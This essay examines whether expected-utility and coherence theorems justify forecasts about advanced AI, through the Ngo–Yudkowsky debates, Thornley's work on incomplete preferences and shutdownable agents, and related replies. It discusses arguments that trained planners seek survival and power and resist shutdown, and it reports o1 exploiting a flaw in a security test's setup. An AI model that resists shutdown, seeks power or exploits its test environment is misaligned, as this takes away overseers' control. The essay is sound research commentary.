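# Can expected-utility theory support confident predictions about advanced AI?

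## The dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky over untested theories

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Economists use it to model how people invest or buy insurance, and engineers use it to design systems that make decisions. Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence also use it to predict how AI systems far more capable than people would behave. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently capable systems will, by default, pursue outcomes in roughly the way the theory describes, and that the likely result is human extinction, because nobody knows how to make them pursue the right outcomes. Many critics accept the mathematics but doubt that a theory with no record of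 successful forecasts can justify such a grave conclusion.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, put that doubt to Yudkowsky in September 2021. They typed their conversations on Discord while Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the lightly edited logs as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September with the difference between deep and shallow ways of solving problems, and they argued about evidence on 14 September. In later sessions, they argued over what the language model GPT-3 was evidence for.

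### Expected utility and consequentialism

An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under expected-utility theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a courier can take a main road, which always leads to a result worth 6, or a shortcut, which leads to a result worth 10 if it is open and 1 if it has flooded. If the shortcut has a 70% chance of being open, its expected utility is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 1) = 7.3, so the courier should take it. If the chance drops to 50%, its expected utility is 5.5, so the courier should take the main road.

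Yudkowsky often talks instead about "consequentialism", by which he means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, not the ethical doctrine of the same name. His plainest description of it is navigating a path through time. The courier does this without ever thinking of a number. Yudkowsky insisted on this point because he sees expected utility in anything that gives relative weights to possible futures when it plans, whether or not it does so in words. He also holds that an agent without such weights will let others pump money out of it, a claim that rests on a family of theorems about preferences.

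Ngo tested the idea on an agent whose concept of honour leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might still see honour as helping the agent toward a destination. Ngo objected that people often don't see their own concepts this way. The instinct not to kill, for example, feels like a rule even though evolution produced it. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people have flawed insight into their own structure, not that they depart from it. Ngo then suggested that human goal-seeking, which evolved for one environment, carries over to a new one only through reflection or because the two environments are very similar. Yudkowsky flatly disagreed, arguing that a simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities. He said that "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple."

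That step lets Yudkowsky reason from humans to machines. It also shows why Ngo wanted some outside check. An observer who can interpret both accepting and refusing money as goal-seeking needs a way to find out when that interpretation is wrong.

### The request for a successful prediction

Ngo asked how much the predictive successes of economics count as evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to survive on the savanna, and their descendants went to the moon. This is good evidence that human problem-solving reaches far beyond the conditions that produced it. But any rival theory of human intelligence also has to account for the moon landing. Ngo said he was asking more narrowly for successful predictions that somebody had made using expected utility theory.

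Yudkowsky replied that novel predictions are rare, because people have usually reached a theory's deep predictions already by shallower routes. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection and predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. He argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even if a sceptic would call it common sense. Organisms could have wanted to roll down hills instead. Ngo agreed that most of a theory's predictions will already be known. But he said the theory of evolution had still led people to a range of novel predictions, and he expected the same of expected utility if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky thought.

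Yudkowsky then did offer an advance prediction, one stated before the result is known. He predicted that when an AI that is "a large blob of layers" is trained until it starts to solve many novel problems, it will tend to put weights on aspects of outcomes and on possible paths through time. It will then use roughly the product of the two to divide limited resources among conflicting plans. This claim about trained networks could turn out false, but it leaves a lot of room for exceptions, because Yudkowsky qualified the multiplication with "by default, usually, roughly". In 2021 it also could not meet Ngo's request for predictions that had already come true.

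Ngo and Yudkowsky then had what may be the most useful disagreement in the log. Yudkowsky said that his forecasts of catastrophe used only the kind of reasoning behind everyday expectations, such as expecting someone who wants money to look for a way around a regulation that blocks one way of making it. Ngo said that any theory can fit what people already know. Yudkowsky answered that this happens only when someone derives the theory's predictions invalidly. But Ngo was disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions validly. A person who already knows the answer can bend a derivation toward it without noticing. Advance predictions guard against this, so they test the theorist's reasoning as well as the theory.

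Yudkowsky objected that requiring a theory to make new predictions leaves nobody anything to work with. The two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, are both in the past. In his view, people can either reason about those two as validly as possible or profess modesty while relying on some other, unstated theory. Ngo argued instead that if a theory of intelligent agency has only two cases to cover, it is a serious omission that nobody has used it to predict anything new about either.

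Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition or probability counted as deep fundamental theories. Ngo said that all three did, and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. For probability, he cited most applications of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve more and more closely as more are added, whatever their individual distributions, provided none varies too wildly. Yudkowsky replied that he should then get to claim every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility, including those for optimal stopping (deciding when to quit searching and take what you have). He called such a claim "cheap and indeed invalid", and said it had little to do with whether these structures appear inside advanced AI. Ngo thought the examples were better than nothing, though he suspected they relied on shallower properties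 of the theory.

A reader of the published log later offered the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Much of that field rests on the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a situation to equal its immediate reward plus the best expected value among the situations the agent can reach next. Programs that start with random values and adjust them until they satisfy this equation have learned to play Atari games. Ngo found the example helpful and wanted more time to think about it. It shows that engineers can get capable behaviour by building expected utility into a program, but Yudkowsky's prediction was about networks that nobody builds that way.

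### Perpetual motion, calculus and metaphor

Yudkowsky uses thermodynamics as his example of a theory that rules things out. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without inspecting the gears. In the log, he introduced this example as a contrast with his confidence about AI, though readers sometimes take it as a description of that confidence. He said that if the question were one of thermodynamics, there would be no debate, and he would just say that nobody can build one of those. He reserves "very strong confidence" for detailed formal theories that have made correct advance predictions. In other cases, he still guesses based on how things look, but he holds the guess less confidently and watches for surprises.

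Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that the theory's lack of a predictive record should lower confidence in it, but disagreed about how much. Earlier that day Ngo had asked how likely it was that a "miracle", meaning some favourable development outside Yudkowsky's model, would save humanity. Yudkowsky put it below 10%, and explained that much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people were to take advantage of one. That is still a strong conclusion for someone without a detailed picture of how events will unfold. Yudkowsky also pointed to political superforecasters, who make well-calibrated predictions about murky matters with no explicit theory. They are an awkward example for him, because people trust superforecasters for their scored records, which his theory lacks.

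Yudkowsky made a better point about consistency near the end of the session. Ngo had asked him to respond to an essay by Christiano on how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had also asked what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. He said much of the essay explained why those theories should not be expected to fit even the known history of hominid evolution. If the lack of a track record of predictions counts against expected-utility theory, it also counts against the alternatives.

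The argument continued in written comments after the log appeared. Ngo now said that most attempts at a grand unifying theory are too vague even to be wrong. Expected utility is well defined in small artificial problems, but he suspected that extending it to large neural networks was more like applying fluid dynamics to the economy. Money does flow and economies can be turbulent, but those similarities don't justify using fluid dynamics to forecast a recession.

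Yudkowsky thought Ngo was confusing empirical claims with logical validities. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical claim, and it gained credibility when astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory and arithmetic are logical validities, true of anything that fits their assumptions. In his view, it made sense to ask Newton how he knew that the planets followed those particular equations, but not to ask him to prove the worth of calculus by showing some valuable object it had produced. Likewise, people should ask how anyone knows that a real AI system ends up close to the abstraction.

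Ngo accepted some of this, and agreed that nobody needs to question the use of calculus in mechanics, where its application is so clearly defined. His more basic worry was that "consequentialism", as Yudkowsky uses it outside toy problems, might not be precise enough to be close to or far from anything. He compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity, on which investors' beliefs change the markets they are about, and which an enthusiast can find nearly anywhere. Ngo wanted advance predictions because they help an outsider distinguish a precise abstraction from an evocative metaphor.

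Yudkowsky's distinction protects the theorems, which no experiment on a neural network could refute, but not the claim that trained AI systems will resemble the agents the theorems describe. That claim is empirical, and by Yudkowsky's own account someone has to give reasons for it. One commenter thought the burden was on Ngo to name the specific way in which AI would fail to fit. Ngo replied that this rule would admit far too many theories, since other people have equally sweeping ones that link AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic, and no outsider has time to refute them all.

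### A correct argument about the wrong subject

Ngo and Yudkowsky had opened that day's session by discussing a case in which events had already tested one of Yudkowsky's abstractions. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main argument that AI capabilities could grow very fast was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. Deep learning researchers later got large gains by training neural networks with far more computing power, without any system having to redesign itself. Yudkowsky said in the log that these events had shifted his views a great deal.

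Ngo drew the general lesson that powerful abstractions get messy when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky disagreed. He compared his argument about self-improvement to the plans of a start-up that prepares to serve a million users but folds because it cannot hire enough programmers to write the app. The start-up's ideas about serving a million users may have been perfectly good, but its fate depended on hiring. He said his own argument was likewise a correct argument about the wrong subject matter, and that "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (Google's chips for machine learning) was another way to get powerful AI. He added that he had only ever offered self-improvement as the way an already general AI would go much further, and that this claim still stood.

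The distinction is fair, but it helps Yudkowsky less than it may seem to. As Ngo replied, a forecast needs an extra premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Once that premise is included, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument about the future. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud. Ngo then applied the point to consequentialism, arguing that the case for extinction needs the same premise and that another surprise in AI would make the premise harder to believe, even if nobody can say in advance what the surprise will be. If someone had told them in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming, they should have trusted the self-improvement argument less as a guide to what mattered.

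Yudkowsky thought another revolution before general AI was quite possible, but he did not accept that it would probably help. He asked why the surprise should affect consequentialism in particular, and in the direction people hope for. He compared expecting this to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball has come up right. History supports him to some extent, since the surprise of deep learning was that rapid progress turned out to be easier than his opponent had argued. But the episode also counts against his confidence, because he reasoned carefully from a theory he still considers sound and missed the development that mattered most.

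### A test on bacteria

Ngo did get one worked-out advance prediction, about microbes, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth proposed it in the comments and said he had seen no data on whether it held.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, and can often make one from another. Suppose it can turn substance A into substance B using one unit of energy, and can turn B back into A without using any. Both abilities are useful, since the surroundings sometimes hold plenty of A and sometimes plenty of B. But running both reactions at once would only waste energy. It would be a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy is better in at least one respect and at least as good in every other. Wentworth extends this to the whole chemical network. He predicts that, at any given time, an observer should be able to assign a value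 to every substance, including energy carriers, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns a more valuable set of ingredients into a less valuable set of products.

In an invented example, A is worth 2, a unit of energy is worth 1, and B is worth 4 when it is scarce. Turning A into B uses A and a unit of energy, together worth 3, and yields 4, so the cell should run that reaction. The reverse reaction turns 4 into 2, so the cell should shut it down. When B is plentiful and worth only 1, the cell should run only the reverse reaction. Running both at once would make sense only if energy were worth nothing or less, because the first reaction requires B to be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, and the reverse requires A to be worth at least as much as B.

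So far the argument involves only utility. Probabilities come in when an organism stores something, such as fat, for later. The value of the store should be a weighted sum of what it would be worth in each environment the organism might face, and the weights should be consistent. If the organism stocks one reserve as though a famine had a 30% chance, it should not stock another as though the chance were 5%.

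Wentworth expected exceptions to his first prediction because cells sometimes spend energy to hold a concentration steady or react quickly, especially in signaling networks, and because his simple version left out the value of information. He therefore also predicted that when a cell seems to waste resources, a closer look will usually reveal a useful function that biologists had missed. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, worried that this made the theory impossible to refute. Wentworth replied that the second prediction could itself be refuted, and that apparent waste with no useful function would count heavily against expected utility theory.

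Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it. It is more precise than anything Yudkowsky offered in the log, though ordinary evolutionary biology already suggests that bacteria will not waste much energy. The utility framework adds the prediction that a single consistent set of values holds across the network, and that is the part worth testing. A successful test would still not be enough to support predictions about AI. A bacterium does not plan, and Wentworth himself treats consistent values and consequentialism as separate properties that can each occur without the other.

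### Deep knowledge as a constraint on hypotheses

Yudkowsky's refusal to follow the usual rules irritated Shimi at first. He then went back through more than a decade of Yudkowsky's writing and published a sympathetic interpretation in December 2021. Shimi thought Ngo and the other critics were asking for the wrong thing, because what Yudkowsky calls deep knowledge is mostly useful for ruling out hypotheses and seldom for identifying the true one.

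The idea goes back to the debate with Hanson. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, depends on human engineers who think at human speed. Anyone who extends the curve past the point where AI systems do the engineering is assuming that the trend will continue after its causes have changed. Shimi's own example was a diner who has had twenty excellent meals at a restaurant and expects another. Without knowing why the food is good, the diner can't tell whether a new cook or supplier will spoil it. Someone who understands the causes can say that certain things won't work, but often can't say what will happen instead.

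Shimi proposed recognising such knowledge by compression, meaning that a person can work out most of what is already known from a few simple principles, without adjusting them for each new case. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky proposes a test of this kind. It asks whether someone who lost a piece of knowledge, such as the proof of Pythagoras's theorem, could rebuild it from the rest of what they know.

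Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who, by Yudkowsky's account, reached general relativity through armchair reasoning about what physical laws tend to look like. A good argument supports the example. Suppose a million theories are equally likely at the outset. Raising one of them to a 10% chance takes about 17 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Raising it from there to 80% takes only about 5 more. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to single out a theory before the decisive experiment, and the usual rules of science provide little guidance on how to do that.

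One of Shimi's readers, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, pointed out that Einstein spent over a year on a wrong approach. Einstein changed course partly because his calculations did not match the observed slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. Shimi conceded that Yudkowsky probably overstates the case but stood by the main point, that Einstein had narrowed an enormous field of theories to a very small one. The reader agreed about the narrowing, but noted that physicists have a great deal of data readily available. A theorist of superhuman AI has no comparable observations to check against, and might not notice a year spent on a wrong approach.

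A constraint can still be tested, because it rules things out. A single working perpetual motion machine would disprove the claim that there can be none. In the September log, Yudkowsky gave one clear example of what his theory rules out. He did not think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to the cellular level and put them on a plate without the world ending. He ruled out much less in the nearer term. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky's model excluded a long period of half-capable AI, between shallow pattern-matching and dangerous planning, but Yudkowsky said it was allowed. In a comment added in November, he said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which people had AI that could dramatically increase world output and actually used it for that, but that no single principle prohibited it.

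## What coherence theorems prove about preferences

Yudkowsky told Ngo that demanding advance predictions from expected utility was like demanding them from calculus. He had in mind a group of results that AI safety researchers call coherence theorems. An agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs are consistent enough to avoid certain self-defeating choices. In another conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described the theorems as many spotlights on a single structure that any plan must share if it isn't clumsy. Nobody disputes the proofs, but people disagree about what the theorems assume and whether they rule out any behaviour at all.

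### Money pumps and the four axioms

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time strongly enough to pay one unit of money for the item it likes better. It starts with A and 100 units. It pays one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but only 97 units, and after ten rounds it has 70. Every swap looked like an improvement, but the agent would have done better to refuse them all. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump. An agent can lose money this way even if nobody is trying to exploit it. In an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis.

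An agent might avoid a money pump by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. Philosophers found a pump that works even on agents who reason backward from the last trade, but it assumes the agent expects to choose rationally even in situations it could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, presents a pump that doesn't need this assumption.

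Expected-utility theory requires much more than preferences without cycles. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
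- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the chance of X is high enough, and loses to Y when that chance is low enough.

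An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, then an outcome Y has a utility of 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing Y with this gamble in any lottery. Replacing every outcome this way reduces a lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

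To infer that an agent maximises expected utility from the fact that it avoids sure losses, we have to show that violating any of the four axioms exposes it to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. Gustafsson tried to do this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He found what he considers compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, and so on without limit. That is strange, but the agent gets a small reduction in risk for its penny, so it has not taken a sure loss.

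### Thornley's case against completeness

In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, published *There are no coherence theorems*. It disputes an argument that sufficiently advanced AI will act as though it maximises expected utility. The argument's first premise is that theorems show an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices fit some expected-utility function. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise.

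Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves dominated strategies. Savage's derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. They show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money however things turn out, but they constrain only beliefs.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do badly. A policy fixes an action for every possible observation, and it is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes a complete and transitive ranking of how well each action turns out in each circumstance, so it can't show that an agent without such a ranking will do badly.

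Thornley argues that an agent who has to choose between two options may choose arbitrarily without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot has a dollar added, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out. Doubts about the axiom are old, and Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes a verdict that it is "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms.

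Thornley credits the philosopher Ruth Chang with a money pump for agents with gaps. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but ranks B neither above nor below either of them. It starts with A. Someone offers B in exchange, and since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. Someone then offers A− for B, and it may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would refuse the second trade, because it would prefer B to A−.

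However, the agent with the gap doesn't have to accept both trades. Thornley proposes the rule that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent refuses A− because it has already given up A, and it keeps the album.

He also proved that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backward from later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences only if the agent preferred Y to Z and the rule barred Y for being worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z would be worse than X too, and an agent that had looked ahead and seen only options worse than X would have taken X.

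As worded, the rule lets an agent end up with something worse than it could have had. Suppose the agent can keep A or swap it for B, and can then swap B for A+, which is better than A. The rule permits the agent to keep A, because it has not previously turned anything down, even though two trades would have got it A+. Thornley noticed this flaw in an older rule of Wentworth's, which was to trade only for something strictly better. To fix it, the agent must also look ahead and reject any plan whose result is worse than that of another available plan.

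Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences compel it at each step. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available. On that assumption, having once held A cannot make it wrong to choose A− over B. Taking both trades is still a mistake, and a mistaken series must contain a mistaken step, so the first trade must be the mistake. Gustafsson builds the pump on this result. Thornley replied that a forecast about AI needs a different assumption, that advanced systems will actually ignore their past choices. A system with a memory can follow Thornley's rule, and has a good reason to. One commenter pointed out that this takes up memory the system might put to better use, but that drawback has to be weighed against others, and no theorem settles the question.

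This problem also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume complete preferences. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he argues that the standard money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. A one-cent bonus will get it to swap A for C, and the pump can start. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, a cent may not get it to swap, so nobody can force the first trade.

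### Do agents gain by filling the gaps?

Some readers thought Thornley's conclusion only followed from how he defined "coherence theorem". One compared his post to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections need not meet the theorems' assumptions. Thornley didn't mind people using the term loosely, but the argument about AI would still be missing a premise. The same reader objected that hardly anyone believes the extreme claim, since a powerful AI could easily be inconsistent about some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was denying a much weaker claim, that such an agent would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

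Others argued that decision theory concerns only what agents do. From outside, an agent that gives up A for B and then refuses A− looks as though it values A and B equally. After enough trades, its preferences might look complete. Another commenter replied that this sequence shows only that the agent doesn't prefer A or A− to B. An observer could learn more by offering it a fresh choice between A− and B. An indifferent agent would always take B, while an agent with a preference gap might take either. This answers the point about definitions, but the difference may hardly matter for predicting an agent that rarely meets a fresh choice.

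*Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), makes a more ambitious reply. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, but Soares persuaded him otherwise. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they have mushroom and can reach pepperoni only through anchovy, they keep the mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

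Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract in which John allows some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David allows some from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities of these swaps so that their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. Suppose the contract cuts their chance of mushroom from 30% to 20% and raises their chance of pepperoni from 30% to 40%, with anchovy staying at 40%. In the example, each of them values pepperoni one point above mushroom, so each expects to gain 0.1 points. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

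Wentworth and Lorell presented this as an intuitive sketch, with several problems left open. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They must also agree about which offers are likely, and bargaining between them might break down. Applying the example to a single agent raises a more basic difficulty, because the loss comes from vetoing every trade that isn't a strict improvement. An agent following Thornley's rule may swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without any contract, because it has no preference against either swap. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answered Wentworth and Lorell with theorems showing that agents can keep their preferential gaps without playing strictly dominated strategies.

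The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to create such gaps deliberately. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will let people turn them off. Thornley and colleagues' *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a version in which the agent has no preference between courses of events of different lengths, though it can have preferences among those of the same length. It would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. No single utility function can represent these preferences. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, though, such an agent would be under pressure to close the gaps and might lose the property that made it safe.

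Philosophers have also found a problem with incomplete preferences that doesn't involve trading. Suppose someone scores careers on income and fulfilment, and prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected score on both. Law scores 4 on income and 0 on fulfilment, playing the clarinet scores 0 and 4, and teaching scores 1 and 1. This person prefers neither law nor the clarinet to teaching. But a coin flip between law and the clarinet has an expected score of 2 on each scale, so they prefer the coin flip to teaching. Lederman shows more generally that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both independence and the principle that one lottery is better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's.

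*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) combines that principle with a weak rule about improving some people's prospects without worsening anyone else's, and uses the two to argue against many kinds of incompleteness in morality and in what is good for a person. These arguments are serious as claims about how values ought to fit together, but weaker as predictions, because the person with the coin ends up with a career they do not rank below teaching and so has no loss to regret.

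### Utility over whole histories

In 2018, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate objection that would hold even if every agent had complete preferences. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function can assign values to whole histories of the universe.

Any agent can be described as maximising some utility function. An agent's policy specifies the action it would take after each possible history. We can define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy picks action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps the agent scores 10, and an agent that departs from the policy scores less, so the original agent maximises U. Similarly, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that awards a point for each twitch. The trader who lost three units in the money pump maximises a function that awards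 a point for each of those swaps and ignores the lost units.

The axioms allow this. When outcomes are whole histories and no chance is involved, independence and continuity impose no constraints. The agent only needs a consistent ranking of histories, and some such ranking always places the history it chose above those it did not. So we can predict nothing about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

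Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent machine just to twitch, but pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build machines. He disputed the inference from intelligence alone to goals, and from there to the dangers of pursuing them, but did not argue that advanced AI is safe. One of those dangers is that maximising even a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. With functions like U, a slight error might mean giving a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, which would not be catastrophic. The danger comes from errors about broad goals, and the theorem doesn't show that an intelligent agent has such goals.

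Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to limit what the utility function can depend on. If the trader cares only about money and which item it holds, it has wasted three units.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) makes this precise for a small artificial world. An agent moves between states one step at a time, without chance, and only its final state has value. Suppose a robot can get from any room in a building to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. When it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could go to the hall, so if it is acting optimally, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall. When it starts in the hall, it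 stays there too, so the hall must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The two rooms must therefore be worth the same. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms have equal value.

The general proof works backward from the end, calculating the best final value reachable from each state. If the agent sometimes picks one state over another and sometimes does the reverse, with both available each time, the final states these choices lead to must be equal in value. If a chain of such reversals links all the final states, the only values that fit the behaviour are trivial ones, which rate every final state equally. Otherwise, some non-trivial values fit. The theorem therefore rules out some behaviour for an agent with non-trivial values, without relying on trades or swindlers. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who object that anything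 can count as a utility maximiser have usually misunderstood coherence, which concerns utility over specific things. They exempt Shah, who they say knew that his point was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different one.

The toy theorem is a good answer to the claim that coherence is always empty, but it doesn't address Thornley's objection. It assumes completeness, because it gives every final state a number and numbers are always comparable. A robot with preferential gaps between the rooms might also stay wherever it started, and it would never end up in a room it liked less than one it had passed up. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails once the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem therefore does not yet support Yudkowsky's more specific prediction that trained networks will weigh outcomes by something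 like probability.

One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted the proof but asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to care about outcomes, as the agents it covers do. Many understandable preferences are partly about how outcomes come about. The agent in Ngo's example that turns down money for honour cares about what it does as well as what it ends up with, and a utility function over histories can reasonably represent that. The mathematics cannot determine whether AI systems will care mostly about outcomes. That depends on how people build and train them, though Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that there will be some pressure towards caring about outcomes.

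## From theorems to trained AI systems

A coherence theorem describes an agent that already has preferences. Forecasting what an AI system will do also requires the premise that training, or the system's own efforts to correct itself, will remove its inconsistencies and leave something that plans toward outcomes. Thornley's and Shah's objections to the theorems don't settle whether this premise is true, since training might produce consistent planners for reasons no theorem covers.

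### MIRI's argument from competence to planning

In November 2021 Shah wrote a four-step summary of the case Yudkowsky had made to Ngo, and Yudkowsky corrected it by email. The exchange opens *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log in MIRI's series.

1. Developers will keep improving AI until it is generally capable. Then either some system destroys the world, or somebody first uses one for an act big enough to stop careless developers.
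2. Either outcome takes plans that reshape the world. The simplest way to get such plans is to forecast events, look for obstacles and search for routes around them. Long lists of shallow heuristics are unlikely to be enough.
3. Developers select systems for doing impressive things, so they will eventually select systems that plan this way. This selection does not fix what the plans are for, and most goals give a planner reasons to survive and gain power, which would lead to extinction.
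4. No method that anyone has suggested prevents this.

Yudkowsky had tailored this argument to Ngo's questions, so he asked Shah not to call it his main one. Shah had also written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the goals, but Yudkowsky preferred to say that people should expect a catastrophe by default.

The argument depends on the claim that hard tasks require planning, so that training on hard tasks produces planners. None of these steps uses a money pump. Expected-utility theory describes good planning, but it does not show that training will produce good planners.

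Yudkowsky and Soares rely on training in the same way in their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a network trained to succeed at hard problems comes to behave as though it wants things, because giving up at the first obstacle scores badly. One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a hidden file, but the server had failed to start. o1 exploited a flaw in the testers' setup to start the server with an instruction to print the file. They also argue that developers won't get the wants they train for. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but whose descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. The o1 episode is good evidence of persistence within a task that somebody set, but much weaker evidence that a model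 will have lasting goals of its own.

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, defends the more modest claim that coherence can make some behaviour likelier without ruling any out. Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but a function that an observer can fit to a system from outside may not match the preferences inside it. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount in return for evening-only access. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

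Grace sees three ways for such pressure to act: an agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may fix it or select for coherence, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. A reformed agent will probably resemble the old one with less internal conflict. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal. It will also waste less effort working against itself, so it should usually pursue its goals more forcefully.

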